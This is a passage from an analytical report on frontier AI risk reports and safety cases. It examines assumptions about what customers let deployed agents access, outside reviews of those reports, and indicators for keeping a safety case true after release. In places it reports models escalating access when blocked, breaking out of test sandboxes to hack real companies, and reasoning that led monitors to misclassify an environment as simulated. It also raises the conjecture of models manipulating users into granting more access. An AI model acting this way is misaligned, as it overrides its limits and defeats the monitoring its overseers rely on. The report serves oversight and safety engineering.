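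The February report covers all of Anthropic's activities, so it has to cover its customers. On sabotage, however, it describes customers' use in the same words as the Opus 4.6 report, including the admission that Anthropic knows less about it. It also briefly assesses Claude Gov, a version of the model for government customers. Such an assessment can show whether the model behaves differently, but not which databases an official has connected to it.

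The chapters on weapons treat outsiders differently. There the danger is a person who wants the model's help, and Anthropic runs safeguards on customers' requests. Classifiers block dangerous content in real time, and Anthropic vets users by hand before exempting them from those filters. Anthropic can attack and repair these enforced limits itself, and it pays outsiders to look for ways around them.

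The "access controls" in the weapons chapters restrict people's access to the model, so they are not evidence for an access claim, which is about the model's access to money, systems and credentials. A vetted biologist, for example, may still give her agent an administrator's password. The chapters do show that Anthropic can impose a limit on every customer when it considers the danger serious enough, so the lack of any such limit on what agents may reach is partly a choice.

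### A report that left customers out

In April 2026 Anthropic gave a small number of customers early access to Claude Mythos Preview, which was much better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering and cybersecurity. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". The report no longer considers the two pathways through other AI developers and governments. Anthropic explains that the lack of a general release reduces the risk from external use enough to leave them out.

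This assumption deserves the strongest label, because Anthropic decides who gets the model. But it limits the number of customers, and the rating also depends on what each of them permits. Suppose, with invented figures, that Anthropic had chosen 50 ordinary companies and that each had a one in 100,000 chance of granting dangerous access. The chance that at least one did so would be about 0.05 per cent. If it had chosen 50 companies that run critical systems, and each had a one in 100 chance, the figure would be about 39 per cent:

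1 − 0.99^50 ≈ 0.39

Choosing customers carefully can therefore raise the risk, as screening by reputation can. Anthropic could have closed the gap by describing what the early customers' agents were allowed to access, which would have been far easier for a small group than for the general public.

Anthropic is much more direct about its own use. Mythos Preview had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to perform most of the actions in the six remaining pathways. Anthropic concludes that it "cannot rely solely on limited affordances" to rule out any of them. During training, the model had sometimes escalated its access when something blocked it. Anthropic knows the most about its agents' permissions and can change them at will, but it still did not base its conclusion on them alone. A developer that wants to base a conclusion on permissions it has never seen should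 have to explain why it is in a better position to do so.

The April update also has a useful method for separating the parts of the argument. Anthropic asks whether the model would attempt a harmful action, and whether the attempt would succeed despite the safeguards:

P(harm) = P(attempt) × P(success | attempt)

Evidence about the model's aims helps estimate the chance that it attempts harm, and applies, with some caution, wherever the model runs. Monitoring and security affect the chance that an attempt succeeds, but most of Anthropic's measures don't apply when the model runs elsewhere. Suppose the chance of an attempt is one in 10,000. If an attempt inside Anthropic succeeds one time in 100, the chance of harm is one in a million. If an attempt at a customer without monitoring succeeds one time in five, the chance of harm is one in 50,000, or 20 times as high.

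Limited access could make up the difference, since an agent's attempts can't succeed if it can't reach anything important. In this example, limited access would have to block 95 per cent of the attempts that would otherwise work. Access therefore matters more outside the developer than inside, where other safeguards also reduce the second term. Yet the published evidence about access is thinnest for use outside the developer.

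### Why the rating rose in August

Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 again includes the risk from customers in its analysis. It bases its argument on eight main claims. Four concern the model itself: that it probably lacks strong covert capabilities, that its known misalignment does little expected harm, that severe misalignment across all settings is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, and that severe misalignment confined to particular settings also does little expected harm. Claim 5 covers what would happen if a model did misbehave, with internal and external use considered separately.

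| Part of Claim 5 | Conclusion about catastrophic harm | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible threats from internal use, apart from deliberate poor work spread over many tasks | Likely to be mitigated | Six pages |
| Irreversible threats from internal use | Likely to be mitigated | Two pages |
| External use | Unlikely compared with internal use, and somewhat likely to be mitigated | One page |

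"Somewhat likely" is a weaker claim than "likely", and Anthropic is candid that its safeguards work less well for customers' use than for its own internal use. An appendix of at least seven pages describes the monitoring of internal use.

The comparison with internal use is harder to rely on because it gives no figure for either kind of use and can become false without any change in the model. Suppose external use carries a quarter as much risk as internal use. If customers then connect more systems and the external risk quadruples, it equals the internal risk, and the total has risen by 60 per cent. Anthropic's internal records would show nothing unusual. The comparison is only an expectation, because it depends on what customers later permit, and a reviewer should ask how Anthropic would notice that it no longer held.

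Without the page on external use, the claims about the model would still partly support the conclusion of "low". But those claims allow that the model may misbehave in certain settings, and the argument would not explain what prevents harm if a customer happens to create one. The argument therefore depends more on the access assumption in August than it did in February, when Anthropic thought the lack of dangerous goals was largely sufficient for the government pathway.

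The August report raised the misalignment risk rating from "very low" to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* dates the report to 14 August and says it covers the period up to 15 July. In a later system card, Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in tests of its models' cyber skills, so the change had little to do with customers. The evidence could still plausibly have supported "very low".

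Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes incidents in which an assumption about access failed. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a set-up error had left the models connected, and they entered real companies' systems. Anthropic revised its view of the models' behaviour as a result. It could equally have lowered its confidence in statements about what an agent can reach, because this statement was wrong in a test that specialists had built.

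Limits that a developer controls can also have gaps. The Next Web, citing the same document, reports that Anthropic ran 133 million exchanges with contractors over eleven months while its bioweapon filters were off. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, lists among its topics an instance of "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". A reader who labels a safeguard "enforced by the developer" should also ask which groups of users and agents it covered, and for how much of the period.

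### What METR was in a position to check

An outside review makes a risk report more credible, but only on matters the reviewers could examine. In its review of the Opus 4.6 report, METR (2026) lists the following public evidence: Anthropic's report and system card, outside research, METR's own measurement of how long a task the model can complete, and early results from tests METR hadn't released. Anthropic also gave METR an unredacted version of the report and other non-public material. The public items are good evidence about the model's abilities, but none of them is a sample of what customers let the model access.

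A safety case that quotes a sentence about customers' access from a risk report should give the date of the version quoted, because the wording can change. METR (2026) reviewed the 11 February and 3 March versions of the Opus 4.6 report and expected Anthropic to update the public text to match the later one. Anthropic has also published more than one wording of the introduction to its April update.

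METR's August review of the misalignment section was lighter. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but made no redactions. After Anthropic gave feedback, the reviewers clarified some wording and improved some of their methodology but changed none of their conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, summarizes METR as questioning the method but affirming that the risk is low.

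Reviewers who work from the developer's report can question its reasoning, such as why external use gets one page or whether "unlikely compared with internal use" follows from the evidence given. But they can't discover, for example, that a payment processor has given an agent its administrator's password, because the people who wrote the report don't know that either. METR's agreement that the risk is low therefore adds confidence in Anthropic's argument about its models, but very little in any assumption about customers.

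Deeper access can change what reviewers conclude. Anthropic gave METR a private version of its risk report and extensive other data for a review of the section on automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But METR thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. A comparable review of external use would need the developer's records of agents' tools and payments, the results of any customer audits, and permission to contact some customers.

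### Google DeepMind and OpenAI

Other developers' published arguments have the same imbalance. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot assessment run with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI between 16 February and 16 March 2026. It covers the agents these companies use internally, which is a reasonable place to begin because each company sets those agents' permissions and can show them to a reviewer. The results can't support claims about the far larger number of agents that the same companies sell.

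Barrett and colleagues reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case on scheming and showed that such a result may not carry over to a customer. In this report's terms, an argument labelled as a fact about the model contained an assumption that the developer enforces, which was Google's oversight of its own deployments.

Apart from that oversight, the evidence is about the model's own abilities, such as how well it can evade monitoring. A customer like RobotCorp can use that evidence as long as those abilities remain weak.

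A risk report may make an assumption about access without mentioning access, through phrases such as "in our deployments" or "under current oversight". When a report labels an argument "inability", readers should check whether each piece of evidence would still hold if someone outside the developer ran the model with full permissions.

Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have general frameworks for dangerous capabilities, the Frontier Safety Framework and the Preparedness Framework. Both set capability thresholds and call for stronger safeguards once a model reaches one. A developer can apply these thresholds without knowing anything about customers' permissions, which makes them easier to check than access claims. For the same reason, readers can't infer how many agents hold payment credentials from where a model stands against a threshold.

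OpenAI's most detailed published evidence on agents' permissions comes from its own staff's use of Codex. A safety case could cite the Auto-review figures as evidence that most ordinary work stays inside a sandbox. To apply the figures to customers, OpenAI would have to show how many keep the same sandbox and policy.

Access assumptions are easiest to check in a safety case for training a model, because the developer builds the environment, issues every credential and can cut the network connection. The developer can label each assumption "enforced by the developer" and invite a red team to disprove it. Caution is still needed even there, because Anthropic's Mythos Preview looked for more access when its environment blocked it. Once the developer sells the same model, it can reuse the tests of the model's behaviour but not the statement that the agent had no bank card, because customers can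 give the agent one.

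## Keeping the safety case true after release

On launch day, a developer may have good evidence that few customers let its agents pay without a limit. But the claim in the payments example covers six months, and customers keep connecting their agents to new things. If the claim becomes false in the third month, the developer has to notice and have a response ready.

Most work on AI safety cases doesn't cover what happens after release. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) analysed 112 studies and found that at most 10 per cent linked their claims to monitoring and decisions during operation. Feakins and colleagues suspect that this omission has affected how AI safety researchers see safety cases, and cite one paper that takes a safety case to mean that testing can stop once the developer has made its argument. Safety engineers in other fields reject that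 view, though they know the temptation to stop there. Kelly was already criticising "safety case shelf-ware", meaning safety cases that are written and then left unused, in 2008.

### How permissions grow

Permissions accumulate because granting one solves an immediate problem, while removing one rarely does. Suppose the furniture retailer's agent starts with three credentials, and the staff add one a month and remove none. After six months it has nine, and the number of pairs it could combine has grown from 3 to 36. One such pair might be a credential that gives access to private data and another that lets the agent send data outside the company.

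Some of this growth begins when an agent uses an existing key for a trial and keeps it afterwards. ITPro adds that the agent then gets wider permissions as it takes on new tasks, and that it may keep the access of the employee who created it even after that employee changes jobs. This is believable, but ITPro gives no figures for how often it happens.

There is better evidence that customers have more tools to connect. Stein, who found a shift towards tools that take actions, also identifies financial transactions as an area where potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast. Tools are also becoming easier to make. The share of new MCP servers that programmers built with AI assistance rose from 6 per cent in January 2025 to 62 per cent in February 2026. But data on published tools don't show which ones customers have connected.

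Anthropic has more relevant evidence. It found that experienced Claude Code users approve everything automatically about twice as often as new users, although people who distrust agents may stop using them before they become experienced. The Decoder highlights the same study's claim of a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. If Anthropic is right, customers have a reason to grant more autonomy even if the models stop improving.

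The effect of prices and competition is mostly conjecture. Stix and colleagues expect growing economic pressure to use AI systems in complex, high-stakes work and to give them broader permissions for it. In a sample of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic found that the value of the typical task, estimated from freelance job postings, rose by about 25 per cent between October 2025 and April 2026. More valuable tasks may need more access, but that is an inference. A price cut could also plausibly lead the retailer to hand over small jobs that weren't worth automating before, each with its own credential.

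A new model can make an access assumption false even if no customer grants new permissions, as Anthropic's agent for investigating failures showed. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) points out that developers are actively working to add some of the abilities that would undermine such a case. The reviewers therefore want every case to explain what observed behaviour would invalidate it. For an access claim, the developer should repeat the red team's test of reachable access with the same sets of credentials before moving existing customers to a new model.

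Stix and colleagues also suggest planning for the possibility that future, highly advanced systems will manipulate poorly informed users into granting them more access. This remains conjecture, but a developer can watch for it with little effort by comparing how often users grant an agent's requests before and after a model change. If the share rises from 40 to 60 per cent on similar tasks, the new model may be making more sensible requests or arguing for them more persuasively. Someone would have to read a sample of the requests to find out which.

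### Test environments that were open to the internet

This year several developers discovered that their own safety tests had relied on a false assumption about access. Irregular, an Israeli company that tests models' cyber skills before release, had built the test environments. Claude entered real companies' systems from some of these environments, although it had been told it was offline. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) blames a misunderstanding with Irregular and says that neither company knew about the error. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* likewise calls the internet access unintentional. Irregular's engineers had also given a fictional target a name that matched a real web address, and their background check had missed the match.

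Anthropic found the error by searching its own records, not through an alarm. It decided to search them after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. Anthropic began reviewing 141,006 test runs on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had identified three incidents, the earliest from about three months before, in April. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July. The two organisations it could reach hadn't noticed anything.

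Even that search was incomplete. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, Anthropic found a set it had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

Meta and Google had the same problem. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who attributed Meta's case to "a misconfiguration by Irregular". Google's case dates from May, according to *Google says its Gemini AI model hacked three other companies* (The Irish Times, 2026). Irregular told Google at the end of July. Google confirmed the case publicly only in September, after a newspaper had reported it, so a count of public reports in August would have missed it. Google saw no need to disclose the case because its model had done no damage, though it made sure that the three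 companies knew.

A reviewer shouldn't treat these as independent failures. In ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026), an Irregular spokesperson says Google's problem was the same one that had affected the other companies. One supplier's mistake made the same assumption false for several developers at once. This is a common-cause failure, and the same kind of failure can affect customers who copy one another's set-ups.

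Bad outcomes were also a poor way to detect the wrong setting. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. Suppose the connection was open in every run and one run in 10,000 led to an incident. The chance that 3,000 runs would pass without one is then about 74 per cent:

0.9999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.74

Trying to load an outside web page from inside the environment would have shown on the first run that it was not sealed. Without that test, a developer who saw 3,000 clean runs might wrongly conclude that it was sealed.

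Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) concedes that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to run tests, by default, in a hardened sandbox that can connect only to the model's API, and to verify this before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access, and to confirm that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task often look for other ways to complete it. During the run, a monitor should end the exercise if the model goes out of scope.

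Anthropic also wants partners to phrase boundaries as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a setting is wrong, the description becomes false, but the instruction still applies.

Irregular has cut off internet access for the models it tests until it has a new process, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). It also plans to write down each test's assumptions with its customers and recheck them before every run. One reason is that an assumption can become false even if the test hasn't changed, for example if somebody registers a web address that matches a fictional company's name.

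These cases are good evidence that relying on another company's settings is risky. The developers had a contract with one specialist firm, and the assumption was simple enough to state in a sentence, but it was still wrong for months. A developer that sells to thousands of firms has less contact with each of them and fewer records to search afterwards.

These incidents are much weaker evidence about how agents behave for ordinary customers, because the models were running without their usual cyber safeguards and their task was to break into something. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in normal use. It reports that, in its own tests, Claude Fable 5's cyber classifiers would have blocked all three of the original incidents, and the checks in Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two. METR is investigating independently, but its November report on Anthropic is separate from that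 investigation, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes.

The cases also don't show how often a retailer gets a permission wrong. *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, who asks what chance other organisations have of containing these models if their makers can't. Her worry is reasonable where a customer runs similar tests, but a retailer's agent that copies order forms has little reason to try to escape containment.

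### An indicator for every assumption

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous vehicles, uses safety performance indicators to link a safety case to what happens on the road. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) explains that each indicator belongs to one claim in the safety case and compares a measurement with a threshold. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim counts as violated. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) adds that an indicator needs a stated exposure, meaning the period or number of events it covers. "Few agents have unrestricted payment rights" is therefore too vague, but "fewer than 80 contracted deployments have unrestricted payment rights in any week" would do.

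The standard doesn't allow developers to rely only on lagging indicators, which count things that have already gone wrong. Developers also need leading indicators, which give warning before a serious loss. For an access claim, the number of fraudulent payments by agents is a lagging indicator, and the number of agents able to make them is a leading one. The difference is crucial for catastrophes because the first event a lagging indicator records may be the catastrophe itself.

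*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends that engineers write down the following for each condition they monitor in a robot: the assumption, the signal and how often it updates, the threshold, the response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve the matter. A developer could do the same for its access assumptions. The thresholds below are invented.

| Assumption | Indicator | Reopens the case at | Owner | Prepared response |
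|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few contracted agents can make large payments without approval | Deployments with a payment tool and no spending limit on file, counted weekly | 80 deployments | Head of payments | Suspend unapproved payments for those deployments within five days |
| Most users of the developer's own product keep the sandbox on | Share of sessions without it, counted daily | 5 per cent | Head of the coding product | Narrow the default within a day, so that only an administrator can turn the sandbox off |
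| No agent can administer a payment processor alone | Processors without proof that a person must approve commands, checked before service starts and daily afterwards | One processor | Head of security | Cut off the processor's agent at once, using a rehearsed handover |
| A new model can reach no more than the old one with the same credentials | Red team's test, repeated before each model change | One newly open route to the harm | Head of the red team | Keep existing customers on the old model |

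The safety case should give each owner's name and job title. Each owner must be able to order the response without asking the sales department, and needs a deputy for nights and holidays. The people who wrote the case then replace the old measurement with the new one and decide whether their conclusion still holds.

*Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025), which deals with automated vehicles, requires the safety argument to remain valid at all times after deployment. A developer cannot meet this requirement if crossing a threshold means that the claim is already false, as in UL 4600, because any response would come too late. The developer can instead set a limit above which the claim is false and a lower threshold that triggers a response early enough to keep the measured value below the limit.

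Some reasons to reopen the case won't show up in any indicator. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* mentions new laws, standards and safety mechanisms. An incident at another company is also a reason, since one prompted Anthropic to search its records.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) notes that a lack of violations should intuitively strengthen confidence in a claim, but that only periodic reviews or expert judgement can currently take account of it. The paper proposes a way to update confidence while the system runs. Before treating a lack of violations as support for an access claim, the developer should rule out a broken monitor. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists stale information, gaps in coverage, wrong thresholds, interruptions of service and too many alerts among the ways monitors fail.

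When Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact, the monitors missed the incident involving Claude Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. An access indicator should therefore count things like tool descriptions and spending limits on file, which don't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Each month, the developer can also set up a few deployments without a spending limit and check whether the count includes them.

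### From breach to response

Suppose the developer in the payments example now sells its model only where it can see the traffic, and allows at most 200 contracted deployments to have unrestricted payment rights. At $50,000 each, those deployments could spend $10 million. The agents limited to $5 can together spend about $9.9 million, so the total stays just under $20 million, the cost of the outside attack.

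The developer can't count unrestricted deployments directly, because the spending limit on a customer's card doesn't appear in API traffic. Instead, it counts deployments that have a payment tool but no proof of a spending limit on file, and cautiously treats them all as unrestricted. Audits suggest that this count includes four out of five unrestricted deployments and misses the rest, such as agents that pay with a card saved in a browser. The limit of 200 unrestricted deployments therefore corresponds to a count of 160.

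The count is rising by four a day, and the developer has set the threshold at 80. The table shows the longest delay under a monthly and a weekly routine.

| | Monthly routine | Weekly routine |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for the next count | 30 days | 7 days |
| Check that the count is right | 7 days | 2 days |
| Owner decides | 3 days | 1 day |
| Response reaches every customer | 14 days | 5 days |
| Total delay | 54 days | 15 days |
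| Count by then | 296 | 140 |
| Estimated unrestricted deployments | 370 | 175 |
| What they could spend | $18.5 million | $8.75 million |

With the monthly routine, the claim has been false for more than a month by the time the response takes effect. With the weekly one, it stays true throughout. The highest threshold that would still work is:

highest threshold = limit − daily growth × delay

For the weekly routine, this gives 160 − 4 × 15 = 100, so a threshold of 80 leaves five days to spare. For the monthly routine, it gives 160 − 4 × 54 = −56. A threshold can't be negative, so the developer would have to shorten the delay or slow the growth before making the claim.

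If the developer took 90 days to notice the breach, about as long as Anthropic took with the incidents from April, the count would reach 440. Before the developer had begun to respond, the estimated 550 unrestricted deployments could spend $27.5 million, more than enough for the attack.

Growth may also speed up. If a popular new payment tool raised it to 40 a day, the count would go from 80 to 160 in two days, and even the weekly routine would be too slow. So the developer should also reopen the case when the daily increase passes a set figure, such as eight. The developer could also watch public tool registries for an earlier warning.

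No such calculation helps with the inside route, where a single administrator's credential at a payment processor is enough. The review of Google DeepMind's safety case cites the trading firm Knight Capital, where a faulty software update in 2012 sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes. The firm lost over $460 million, and the loss did not require anyone to intend harm or hide anything. When damage can happen that fast, the processor's own systems have to block it, and the indicator should confirm that the block is still in place.

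### Taking access back

By the time an indicator crosses its threshold, customers may have organised their work around the access the developer wants to withdraw. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users spend an average of 20 hours a week using it. ITPro warns that a business may already depend on an agent by the time an auditor asks about it.

Anthropic's quick halt in July offers little guidance here because the company was stopping its own tests. This delayed its work, but no paying customer lost an agent. A developer that suspends agent payments for 80 customers will get complaints from all of them, including some who did nothing wrong. If 60 of the 80 have a spending limit but never filed proof of it, three-quarters of the suspensions will affect customers who followed the rule.

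The response should therefore remove as little as possible. The developer can let the agent keep preparing payments but require a person to approve each one until the customer files its proof, instead of turning the payment tool off. If the retailer makes 40 payments a day and each takes 30 seconds to check, the checks take 20 minutes a day. An owner will order this far more readily than a complete shutdown, and can do so before anyone has established which customers are at fault.

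Cutting off a customer can be dangerous. If a payment processor relies on an agent to administer its systems, suddenly removing the agent might cause the outage that the developer fears. The developer should require such a customer to keep staff who can do the work by hand, and to practise working without the agent, perhaps for one day each quarter. If the processor has never practised, the owner may not dare to cut it off, so the safety case shouldn't rely on doing so.

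ITPro recommends giving every agent a named business owner and its access an expiry date. If permissions lapse after 90 days unless the customer renews them, losing one becomes routine. Many customers would probably renew everything out of habit, just as they approve most prompts. The developer could avoid this by automatically renewing only the permissions the agent has used and letting the rest lapse. That would remove many permissions left over from trials with almost no inconvenience to customers, but those in daily use, which are the hardest to withdraw, would remain.

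For those, the developer should tell customers before they buy what will happen when the threshold is crossed, and write it into the contract. Customers can then plan for a week of approving payments by hand. If the developer waits until the count reaches 80, it will be negotiating with customers while the count rises by four a day.
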